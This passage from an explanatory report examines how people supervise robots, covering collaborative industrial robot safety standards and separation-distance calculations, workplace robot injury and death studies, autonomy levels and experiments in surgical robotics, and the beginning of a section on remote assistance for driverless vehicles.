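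Fences also take up floor space and prevent a person and a robot from handling the same part. In the late 1990s, Colgate and Peshkin introduced the idea of a cobot, or collaborative robot, which shares a workspace with a person and can touch them. According to *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022), cobots move more slowly and with less force than earlier robots, which made it possible to remove the barriers around them.

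### Three ways to share a workspace

Without a fence, something else has to protect the worker. Designers mainly use three methods, and they can combine them in one installation.

In hand guiding, the worker holds a control on the robot's arm and moves the arm directly, as surgeons do with some bone-cutting robots. The control normally includes a switch that the worker must keep half pressed. The arm stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in alarm.

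Speed and separation monitoring keeps a gap between the person and the robot. Laser scanners or cameras measure how close people are. The robot slows down as they approach and should stop before anyone can touch it. This method suits robots that have to move fast or carry dangerous tools, because they can run at full speed when nobody is near.

Power and force limiting lets a robot touch a person but restricts how hard it can hit or press. The limit depends on which part of the body the robot touches and whether the person can move away. A hand that the robot knocks aside can tolerate more force than a hand trapped against a table.

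The shape of the tool also matters. If a padded gripper pushes with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object, over an area of 10 cm², the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a metal edge with an area of half a square centimetre produces 200. So an arm that is harmless carrying a sponge may be dangerous when it carries sheet metal.

### How large must the gap be?

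For speed and separation monitoring, the designer has to calculate the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, defines it as the sum of several distances. These include how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops, how far the robot travels at full speed before the brakes act, and the short distance it travels while braking. The sum also includes an intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and a margin for uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot.

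Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot approaching at 1.0 m/s. Once the robot starts braking, it slows down evenly and stops in 0.3 seconds. The table gives the distance for a system that reacts in 0.1 seconds and for one with a slower sensor that needs 0.3 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × (reaction + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
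| Robot's travel during reaction | 1.0 × reaction | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | Fixed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty | Fixed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Total** | | **1.19 m** | **1.71 m** |

The slower sensor adds 52 centimetres to the gap needed on every side from which people can approach. Around a single moving point, the protected circle grows from about 4.4 to 9.2 square metres. In a busy aisle, more people will walk through the larger circle and stop the robot.

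The person's walking is the largest item in both columns, and the designer can shorten it only by making the system react or stop faster. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s halves its stopping time if the braking strength stays the same, and with the faster sensor the distance falls to about 0.79 m. The calculation assumes that people walk, so someone who runs or lunges towards the robot will cover the gap sooner.

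### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install a robot in a particular workplace with its tools, conveyors and safeguards. A new edition appeared in February 2025. According to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

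The standard grew partly because ISO added the requirements for collaborative applications from ISO/TS 15066, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports. The new edition also clarifies the rules for functional safety, which concern how reliably sensors, controllers and software perform protective tasks such as stopping the arm. The Robot Report adds that Part 1 now covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, since an intruder could injure someone by changing a robot's speed limit.

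The 2011 edition dealt with the robot and its tool, and only implied that the assessment should include the parts being handled, the intended use and the safeguards. The new edition covers all of these explicitly, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The supplier IDEC concludes that only an application, not a robot by itself, can be approved as collaborative. A company that buys a "collaborative robot" still has to assess what the arm will carry, how fast it will move and where it could trap a hand.

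The future of ISO/TS 15066 isn't entirely clear. ISO (2025) still lists it on its sales page as a companion to Part 2, while Machine Design expects it to become a separate standard. The United States has adopted the new ISO text as R15.06, and Canada was preparing to publish it as Z434. Legal duties come from laws such as the EU Machinery Regulation, not from ISO standards by themselves.

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* does not cover surgical, military, space or consumer robots, among others, although their designers can use its principles.

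### Deaths and injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), the most detailed count of American deaths, found 41 in 26 years. Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. He searched the written descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and checked each case by hand.

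Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths (83%) and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases (78%), the robot hit or caught the worker while moving under its own power. Most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which had been in factories for decades, so the high share of stationary robots doesn't mean they are more dangerous than mobile ones.

The descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%) mention maintenance. Seventeen of those 24 give the type of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A worker may see a two-minute job like this as part of production and not as maintenance that requires a padlock. The true share could be higher, because some descriptions are very short. The recorded share rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the descriptions also became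 more detailed, so Layne can't tell how much of the rise is real.

The number of deaths barely changed, with seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Over roughly the same years, annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but showing this would require figures on robots in the United States and on how long people spend near them.

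The total of 41 is probably too low. Layne thinks his keywords missed some cases, and IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. The lack of an agreed definition of a robot may explain part of the difference.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Sanders and colleagues, examined 77 severe-injury incidents that employers reported to the federal safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. The researchers called for guards and sensors that can detect a single limb, and for more effort to prevent finger amputations after contact. A sensor that only recognises a whole person in the robot's area may miss a hand reaching into a gripper.

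*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 injury claims, of which 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work. About 87% involved robots on a fixed base. Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and the researchers suggest that better safety standards contributed. They have no data on how many robots Ohio had or how many hours people worked near them, so the cause of the decline remains uncertain.

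In the same study, reviewers classified 76% of the claims as involving collaborative work, based on short accident descriptions. They counted applications such as assembly, welding and material handling as collaborative, and more than half of the descriptions didn't make clear whether the robot was in a cage. The figure therefore isn't evidence that cobots cause most injuries.

Some injuries happened without a collision. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts or loading workpieces. Falls, slips and trips made up 11% of the claims but 30% of the costs. Of the 158 claims from the service sector, 114 came from temporary employment agencies, and most of those workers were in factories when they got hurt. Temporary workers may not know the site or its robots well.

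### A death in a bottling plant

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling company in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018) reconstructs what probably happened. Nobody saw the accident begin, so investigators inferred some of the steps. They describe their findings as preliminary.

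1. A long strip of plastic wrap tore off a pallet and stuck to the vehicle's raised forks.
2. The strip entered the area that the safety sensors monitored. The vehicle treated it as an obstacle, stopped and sounded an alarm.
3. The worker came to remove the plastic, but didn't press the emergency stop first.
4. He bent or knelt under the forks to reach the strip. The sensors did not cover that space.
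5. He pulled the strip away. The sensors no longer detected an obstacle, so the vehicle resumed its task automatically.
6. The forks came down and crushed him against the cover of a wheel.
7. A colleague heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw him slumped over the vehicle. It began to move again, and the colleague ran over and pressed the emergency stop.

The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing any obstacle. The vehicle would then have stayed still until someone reset it by hand. Signs on the vehicle also warned people not to stand under the forks.

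The worker's mistake is easier to understand given that, according to his colleagues, plastic strips often set off the alarms and removing one was routine. A stopped vehicle also looks safe whether or not someone has pressed the button, but if no one has, it can move again once the obstacle is gone.

Automatic restart makes sense when the obstacle is a person crossing the vehicle's path, but it is dangerous when somebody has to reach into the machine to remove the obstacle. The investigators recommended specific training, refresher courses and spot checks, but these depend on workers following the procedure every time, and complacency makes that less likely. The manufacturer could also have required a manual reset whenever the vehicle stopped with its forks raised. This would have protected a worker who forgot to press the button, but someone would have had to go and restart the vehicle after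 every false alarm.

Fences have a similar weakness. NIOSH investigated its first robot-related death in 1984, after a worker entered the area around a die-casting robot without shutting off its power. CDC (1985) concluded that the protection around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate than accidental entry. The Ohio study describes another case, in which an employee reached under an automated vehicle for its safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand. The accident records don't show how often workers bypass a safeguard without getting hurt, which an employer would need to know to judge how well the safeguard works.

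### When the robot stops

Studies of everyday work show that people often have to deal with stopped robots. *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (Sauppé and Mutlu, 2015) covers three American factories that had bought Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen that displays a pair of eyes. One factory used it to bag medical cups, another used it to place plastic tubes in a machine, and the third was retraining it to pack furniture parts. The researchers observed the work and interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators.

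The operators had their own tasks and often couldn't see the robot from where they worked, so they learned to monitor it by listening. Silence could mean that the whole workstation had stopped, and the sound of badly placed objects could mean that one machine had failed while the robot carried on. One operator compared Baxter to a child who has been quiet for too long. Listening is sensible for someone whose eyes are busy, but it only works for faults that change the sound, and factory noise can mask those changes.

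Operators could reset the robot and correct common mistakes. For anything else, they called a maintenance worker, who usually hadn't seen what happened. Neither knew enough to diagnose the problem, so they had to check one component after another. One maintenance worker wanted the robot to explain how to fix it. Stoppages also affected the operators' results, since each had to meet a quota at their workstation.

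The maintenance workers had expected the robot, Baxter, to sense its surroundings and adapt to them, but they had to arrange the conveyors and parts so precisely that it hardly needed to. The operators knew little about this work. They described Baxter as a friend or work partner, while maintenance workers and managers regarded it as another piece of equipment.

Baxter's eyes followed the movement of its arms, which helped people, especially new employees, anticipate where the arms would go next. The screen showed a surprised expression when a person entered the robot's space, but the eyes had no sensors behind them. One maintenance worker said the eyes made the robot seem to know what it was doing. Sauppé and Mutlu warn that a robot should not look safer than it is. Their evidence on operators comes from only three people.

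Companies may also use the word "collaboration" for work that involves little of it. *Working with Bounded Collaboration* (Cheon, Schneiders and Skov, 2022) draws on 115 published case studies of cobots, interviews with 14 people and visits to two Danish companies. It describes a welder who used to clamp metal profiles together, weld them and turn the table by hand. She now takes turns with a cobot. She still clamps the parts, but then walks behind a protective curtain, checks the settings on a tablet about three metres from the robot, presses start and waits for up to a minute and a half while it welds.

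Across the companies, people were left with what Cheon and colleagues call peripheral tasks, such as preparing material, adjusting settings and clearing the robot's errors. The sources tend to favour the robots, because the case studies were marketing material and only two of the 14 interviewees were production workers. Even so, they show that cobots created new work, and one company wanted a dedicated technician on the production line to oversee its robots. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2026) says that successful use depends on people who configure, maintain and repair the robot as well as on the person beside it. If a factory has such people only on the day shift, an operator at night may have to choose between a long stoppage and a risky repair.

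### Pace and extra work

A cobot can make work physically easier and more demanding at the same time. For *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work*, Öborn, Palm and colleagues interviewed 21 employees and managers at a Swedish hydraulics workshop, a university laboratory and restaurants in an amusement park. All three had introduced robots to reduce heavy or repetitive work. At first, the robots brought physical relief and some enthusiasm. Over time, the work became more intense, and people took on more tasks and had fewer chances to talk to one another. In a factory, this could affect safety if workers no longer warn each other about a machine that has been behaving oddly.

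In many warehouses, software also measures how fast people work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon's fulfilment centres, based on workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers. Amazon tracks each person's work with scanners, barcodes and productivity targets. The recorded work does not always match what people have done, and someone has to correct the difference. Earlier research on warehouses found that managers use such measurements as grounds for discipline or dismissal.

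Workers respond with what they call tricks. Cheon and Erickson compare these to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in an aeronautics factory, where workers sped up their machines to beat the quota. Winning relieved the boredom and raised the company's output. Workers may therefore hurry without a manager telling them to.

Tracking productivity can discourage workers from using safeguards, because the safe procedure is often slower. Pressing an emergency stop, removing an obstacle and resetting the vehicle takes longer than just pulling out a strip of plastic. If the tracking system doesn't count that time as work, a careful employee looks less productive than one who takes the shortcut. Interviews can't establish how many accidents this causes, and the report on the bottling plant doesn't mention time pressure. Employers could still remove the incentive to take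 shortcuts by excluding stoppages from productivity figures.

### Robots that move and robots that balance

A fixed arm is dangerous only to people within its reach, but a mobile robot can endanger anyone in the aisles it travels. According to Cheon and Erickson, Amazon has deployed more than 520,000 robotic drive units in its warehouses and sorting centres. The American standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. Suresh and colleagues describe a proposal to define zones around workers based on what each worker can see and hear, so that a robot could sound a warning when it approaches someone from behind or in a noisy area.

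Most wheeled robots stay upright without power, so if something goes wrong, they can brake and switch off their motors. The main remaining danger is a raised or unstable load. The Baxter robot looks partly human, but it stands on a fixed base and doesn't have to balance either.

A two-legged humanoid robot has to adjust its joints constantly to stay upright, so it falls if its power is cut. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly 100 times the energy of a 10 kg arm moving at 1 m/s. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy but could still be seriously injured. The robot could also drop a box it was carrying.

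Engineers distinguish between stops that cut power at once, stops that bring the machine to rest before cutting power, and stops that hold it still with the power on. A humanoid could stand still with its power on, or lower itself into a stable crouch and then switch off. Both options require working motors, sensors and balance software. If a fault in one of these caused the emergency, the robot may be unable to stop safely. A simple switch and mechanical brakes can stop a fixed arm even if its software has failed.

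A controlled crouch also takes time. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and two seconds to reach a stable position, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.36 metres before the robot is safe, compared with 0.64 metres in the earlier example. Maintenance also needs a different procedure, because someone has to support a standing humanoid, seat it or lay it down before a worker can lock out its power.

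In 2025 and 2026, companies were trying out humanoid robots in warehouses and car factories. Existing standards help with hazards such as trapped fingers and unreliable controls, but they offer less guidance on a machine that can fall over when it loses power. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Without a finished standard, each company has to decide for itself how to deal with a fall. The simplest solution is to keep people out of reach of a falling robot and its load, which may require a fence in a crowded warehouse.

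## How do surgeons and clinical teams supervise medical robots?

Surgical teams can't protect a patient by keeping them out of the robot's reach, as factories can with their workers. A patient under anaesthetic also can't step back or press a stop button, so the team has to watch the robot and stop it if necessary. How well they can do this depends on what determines the robot's movements. In most robotic operations, the surgeon controls the movements by hand. Some robots follow a plan that the surgeon has approved, and a few experimental ones choose their movements during the operation.

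### Three ways to operate with a robot

In console surgery, the surgeon sits a few metres from the patient, watches a magnified camera image and moves hand controls and pedals. Robot arms copy the movements inside the patient on a smaller scale. The best-known system is da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which robotic surgery's share of general surgery rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018.

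Plan-following robots, such as the bone-milling robot, work by themselves once the surgeon has started them. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon enters the settings and fixes the eye in position, then the machine cuts a flap in the cornea and reshapes the tissue underneath. In radiosurgery, a machine aims radiation at a tumour from many directions while the staff watch from outside the room.

Robots that choose their own movements are still experimental. Their software processes the camera image several times a second and works out what the arms should do next, so there is no list of movements for anyone to check beforehand.

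| | Surgeon moves the instruments | Robot follows an approved plan | Robot chooses its movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the surgeon watches | The tissue and instruments in close-up, but little of the room | The cutter or the eye, a progress display, and any sign that the patient has moved | The tissue, the instruments and, if the robot displays it, the next step |
| What the surgeon can stop | Every movement, by keeping still or letting go of the controls | The whole sequence, with a button or pedal | The current movement, by giving a command or taking control |
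| What the surgeon can repair | A bleeding vessel, often with the same instruments; if the robot fails, the team removes it and continues by hand | An unfinished bone cavity, by hand; nobody can put back bone or cornea, or withdraw radiation | Much the same as at a console, if a surgeon is ready to take over |

When a robot follows a plan, the surgeon has the best chance to prevent harm before it starts, by checking the plan and how well it matches the patient's body. Stopping the cutter after five seconds prevents most of the damage from a misplaced cut, but the surgeon has to notice that something is wrong.

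For robots that steer catheters through blood vessels, Yang and colleagues propose that the software divide the procedure into subtasks and wait for the doctor to approve the plan for each one, which would give the doctor something specific to check. They also suggest that when complications arise, the robot could take over simple jobs such as suctioning blood so that the surgeon can concentrate on the more difficult work.

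### Is bone milling level 3 or level 4?

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States. From 37,981 records, they identified 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023 and rated each by its most autonomous function.

Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were rated level 1 on the six-level surgical scale, four (8%) level 2 and three (6%) level 3, the highest level any received. The level 3 robots mill bone for hip and knee implants, position needles for prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data in their records, including all three at level 3. The percentages count robot models, so they don't show what share of operations each kind of robot performs.

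Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. They describe milling much as Lee and colleagues do, but the two groups disagree about which part of the work determines the level.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides a medical robot's work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Lee and colleagues consider all four. The milling system's software generates a plan for each patient, the surgeon selects or revises it, and the robot executes it, which is level 3 on their version of the scale. At level 4, the robot would also select the best plan for the surgeon to approve, and it would have to be able to finish the operation without help.

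Gumbs and colleagues look mainly at execution, and they choose level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue. The two groups' ratings can differ even more for other robots. Lee and colleagues give level 2 to a robot that removes prostate tissue with a water jet, because it follows a treatment map made for that patient. It would presumably be level 4 under Gumbs and colleagues' test. Laser eye surgery might drop to level 2 under Lee and colleagues' test, because the surgeon supplies the settings. Lee and colleagues leave radiosurgery machines out of their count because these make no incision.

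A supervisor can use Lee and colleagues' rating to judge how much of the plan came from software and needs checking beforehand, and Gumbs and colleagues' rating to judge whether the surgeon must be ready to stop a machine that is already cutting. A hospital that sees only "level 3" or "level 4" in a brochure can't tell which rating is meant.

Gumbs and colleagues also place pacemakers at level 5 "in all but name", because they sense, decide and act for years without a doctor. This applies the scale too broadly, because a pacemaker makes one narrow kind of decision, while level 5 describes a robot that can handle a whole operation and its complications. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante, 2026) recommends rating individual tasks, which would avoid much of this confusion.

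### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

The best-known experiment with a robot that chooses its own movements came from Johns Hopkins University in 2025. The robot performed part of a gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations in general surgery. Kim and colleagues described the experiment in *SRT-H*, published in Science Robotics.

Before removing a gallbladder, the surgeon has to close and cut two small tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. The robot had to hold the gallbladder, place three clips on each tube and cut between them, a sequence of 17 steps. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical robot software, describes the step of placing the first clip. The left arm pulls on the gallbladder while the right arm brings the clip applier around the duct, closes it, opens it again and withdraws. The clip must stay on, and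 the left arm must then ease the tension. If any part fails, the whole step counts as a failure.

The Johns Hopkins team trained the software on recordings of people carrying out the steps on pig gallbladders outside the body. The software has two layers. The upper layer takes in the camera images and produces a short instruction in ordinary language, either the next step or a correction such as moving one arm to the left. The lower layer turns the images and the instruction into arm movements. If the arm misses the duct, the upper layer can issue a correction and the lower layer can try again.

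Because the layers communicate in language, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it. For example, a surgeon can tell the robot to move its left arm a little without taking over the controls. The team could use these corrections to train the upper layer.

The robot completed the steps on all eight gallbladders in the test without human intervention. None of them had been used in its training. It was slower than a surgeon. Eight successes are too few to establish that it is reliable, because a robot that fails 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

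The experiment tested only clipping and cutting. The robot did not have to find the duct and artery under fat and connective tissue, or detach the gallbladder from the liver. The specimens did not breathe or bleed as a living patient would. A surgeon who clips the wrong duct can cause serious injury, and identifying the right one is harder when inflammation has distorted the anatomy.

The experiment also did not test supervision. Because the robot finished without help, the results don't show whether a surgeon would notice a clip going to the wrong place or how quickly a spoken correction would take effect.

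*SutureBot* (2025) tested another two-layer system on stitching. When a person replaced the upper layer and gave the instructions, the results were nearly the same. The upper layer was apparently about as good as a person at choosing the next step, so the remaining errors probably came mostly from the movements. A supervisor who can only name the next step aloud may therefore be unable to prevent those errors.

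*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested spoken commands to a robot that moves a surgical camera. In ten runs, the robot obeyed "stop" every time, found and followed an instrument tip eight times, and levelled the picture only five times. Its software used only the current image, so it had no record of how the camera had just moved. Ten attempts are too few to establish that "stop" is reliable, and the command had to be transcribed from speech first. A surgeon would still need a physical stop control that doesn't depend on the transcription or the robot's software.

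### Live rabbits and a humanoid assistant

By September 2026, researchers had tried surgical software built with machine learning on live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports appendix removals in rabbits, done with an electrosurgical tool that cuts tissue and seals vessels with electric current. The software learned from surgeons using hand-held instruments fitted with sensors.

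The team tried the software once on each of four rabbits, all on one day. It completed the task in three, controlling the arms for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, one arm was in an awkward position when the software was due to take control. A separate program that checks joint limits worked as intended, aborting the attempt before the software could move anything.

The system also ran other automatic checks, including one that each instrument pivoted around the point where it enters the body, because pivoting elsewhere would strain the opening. The error never exceeded 0.84 mm, and the system would have aborted at 5 mm. Checks like these can react much faster than a surgeon, but this one would not detect an instrument that was pivoting correctly while cutting the wrong tissue.

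Three successes in rabbits are much weaker evidence than a trial in patients would be. In their July 2026 review, Yang and colleagues wrote that artificial intelligence in robotic surgery still mainly assisted clinicians and had not fundamentally changed their practice.

A robot can also help in surgery without operating on the patient. In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) programmed a humanoid robot to fetch instruments and supplies and hand them to a surgeon, and tested it in a simulated operating theatre without patients. The robot keeps separate records of what the people appear to be doing and what it has to do itself. It may fetch gauze because it predicts that the surgeon will need some, but if handing it over depends on disinfection being finished, the robot must wait until it sees or hears evidence of that. If its prediction is wrong, it has only made an unnecessary trip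 to the supply table.

The robot handed over the right object in 14 of 15 single-object trials and completed six of seven longer tasks. When the order of the requests changed partway through, it succeeded in 13 of 16 trials, while a conventional program with fixed steps failed all 16.

Jia and colleagues gave the robot three layers of protection:

- While walking, it slows down near the area around the surgeon and stops at the boundary.
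- During a handover, software that interprets camera images watches for people coming too close. It interrupts the movement and makes the robot back away.
- A separate monitor checks for abnormal forces and joint movements. If it detects any, it stops the robot until someone resets it from outside.

The camera-based protection took an average of 4.8 seconds to respond, and the force monitor took 0.02 seconds. The two systems react to different hazards, so the comparison isn't exact, but 4.8 seconds is very slow at close range, because a hand moving at half a metre per second travels more than two metres in that time. In five tests where the cameras couldn't see the hazard, the robot responded every time with the force monitor on, but only twice with it off. The force monitor responds only after detecting an abnormal force, so contact may already have happened.

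Requiring an outside reset prevents the kind of automatic restart that killed the worker in the bottling plant, but the requirement applies only to the force and joint monitor. After a camera-triggered interruption, the robot can resume the handover once its software classifies the situation as safe, so it could still restart unexpectedly while a nurse is reaching past it.

### The team around the console

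Field studies have found that even a robot with no autonomy changes how a surgical team learns and communicates. The management researcher Matthew Beane studied trainees in robotic and conventional surgery for *Shadow Learning* (2019). He observed operations at five sites over two years and interviewed people about training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, a trainee works beside the senior surgeon throughout, because the operation needs more than two hands. The trainee holds tissue aside at first and gradually does more. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon can control the camera and several instruments alone from a console. Trainees often spent much of the operation watching and got only short turns at the controls.

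Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot. They typically specialised in it early, getting less general training as a result, and spent a lot of time practising on simulators and studying videos. They also did difficult parts of operations with little expert supervision, which went against professional norms. Beane's method is suited to showing how this happened, but it can't establish how common it is today, especially where hospitals have since added a second console or changed their training.

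If a robot fails during an operation, the supervising surgeon may have to finish by hand. A hospital would need to know how often that surgeon has done the operation without the robot, which it can't tell from their years of experience with the machine.

*Operating at a Distance* (Pelikan et al., 2018) is based on two years of fieldwork at two hospitals, using interviews and video. Without a robot, the team stood close together, often touching. The robot separated the surgeon from the others, who had to make more effort to keep a shared understanding of the operation. They also found it harder to sense one another's mood. A nurse standing beside a surgeon may see them struggling with a vessel and reach for a clamp. When the surgeon is at a console, the nurse has to work this out from the screen or wait for a request.

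*The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026) describes how working from a console can affect oversight. The console gives the surgeon a rich view of the tissue but makes it harder to pick up cues from the room. The surgeon can move the camera without asking an assistant, but controlling it is another task that competes for attention. When a function moves to the console, other team members may stop monitoring it, which could make them slower to help if something goes wrong.

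Marano and colleagues want teams to agree on who may start an automated function, who may veto it and who takes charge of a rescue. These roles may need to change during an operation, since an arrangement that works while the surgeon is calmly separating tissue may fail during heavy bleeding. Nobody has yet tested this theoretical framework in practice. Manfredi and colleagues recommend training staff to communicate and to be ready to resume direct control, because automation can reduce the physical work of a procedure while adding to the work of monitoring it.

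### What adverse-event reports show

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports came from an FDA database of device problems reported by manufacturers, hospitals and others, and included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths.

Common malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient, electrical sparks from instruments, and instruments moving when they shouldn't. In 1,104 cases, about a tenth of the total, the team interrupted the operation to restart the system, switch to another surgical method or reschedule. Stopping a surgical robot therefore often leaves the team with more work, and the patient may spend longer under anaesthetic.

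A report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it. The patient may have been very ill, or the surgeon may have made a mistake unrelated to the robot. Some reports are too brief to show the cause. Hospitals also fail to report many events, while publicity or lawsuits can prompt many reports about old cases. Using estimates of the number of operations, Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures. Safety may have stayed the same over that period, or changes in reporting may have offset changes in safety.

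These figures mostly concern robots that surgeons control by hand. They end two years before the FDA first cleared the bone-milling system in Lee and colleagues' count, so they can't show whether plan-following robots are safer. To compare the two kinds of robot, investigators would need to know what the robot was doing by itself at the time, what the surgeon could see, and when anyone tried to stop it. A report of only "unintended movement" includes none of these details.

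### What patients and caregivers expect

Patients seem willing to let a robot do part of an operation if a surgeon stays with them. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. (This is not the Wu who wrote the clinical robotics review mentioned earlier.) Twenty-eight (56%) were highly willing to have an operation in which a robot performed some actions without the surgeon's direct control.

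The patients' willingness depended on what the robot would control. The paper's results section reports that 43% were highly willing to let it control the instruments, although the abstract gives 46%. Only 14% were highly willing to let it make decisions that could cause a disability. Several patients were more comfortable with a robot removing an appendix than operating on a brain.

All 50 patients expected the surgeon to be physically in the room, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. This could be a problem for proposals to have a distant specialist supervise a robot in a small hospital, though some patients saw a benefit in not having to travel. Patients wanted to know how the team would respond to a failure, and 74% said they would need to know how the surgeon would fix one before they could give informed consent.

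Many also feared that surgeons would come to rely on the robot and lose the ability to finish an operation without it. Wu and colleagues consider this fear justified, citing research in which doctors who had used artificial intelligence to find growths in the bowel became worse at finding them without it. This is more direct evidence of skill loss than the older plant studies, but it concerns recognising growths on a screen rather than operating by hand.

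The study is small and comes from one medical centre. The interviewers began by describing the benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which may have made the patients more favourable towards it. The patients were also imagining an operation, and might answer differently if a surgeon they trusted recommended the robot for a real one.

Healthcare workers have concerns about supervision too. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues surveyed 298 of them, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The participants watched short videos of non-surgical robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs and support walking.

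Both groups rated all four robots positively. The walking aid had the highest overall ratings, at 6.1 out of 7 in the United States and 6.6 in Mexico and Chile. The robot that helps patients into bed scored 5.5 and 6.1. Participants in Mexico and Chile liked the robots slightly more but were less likely to expect to use them, perhaps because their hospitals have less money for such equipment. The participants had only seen videos, so the ratings don't measure how they would feel after months of working with a robot.

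In their written answers, participants often said that staff must be able to intervene and that people should remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. Many doubted that robots suited psychiatric wards or children, who might not understand the machine and could be frightened. Some worried that trainees would stop learning to take vital signs themselves.

One participant pointed out that a robot lifting a patient into bed would still need someone to watch it. If it also moved slowly, the caregiver could lose time on a ward with many patients. A hospital that buys such a robot to save labour would have to count supervision as part of the workload, or staff may start leaving the robot alone with patients when the ward is busy.

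## How do remote staff help driverless vehicles, and how does their help fail?

A driverless taxi may have nobody inside who can stop it if it drives badly, and the employee who helps it remotely may be on another continent. Most companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States allow this employee only to give advice, but Tesla also lets its remote staff drive in some circumstances. Both kinds of help have failed on public roads.

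### One request for help

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies sent to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares a remote assistant for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. *Advice, not control* (2026), from Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents respond only when a car sends a request.

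Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. They may close a lane or shift it sideways. The request then goes roughly as follows:

1. The car slows down or stops and sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. According to the Arizona broadcaster ABC15, the questions can be multiple-choice.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question.
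3. The agent looks at live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.
4. The agent chooses an answer. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors show at that moment. It may follow the advice, wait or reject it.
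6. The agent becomes available for the next request, which may come from a different car.

Waymo's letter describes a car that received a path from an agent but waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car took the path once the road was clear. These exchanges take seconds on average. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the situation itself before the agent answers, for example because the obstruction has moved.

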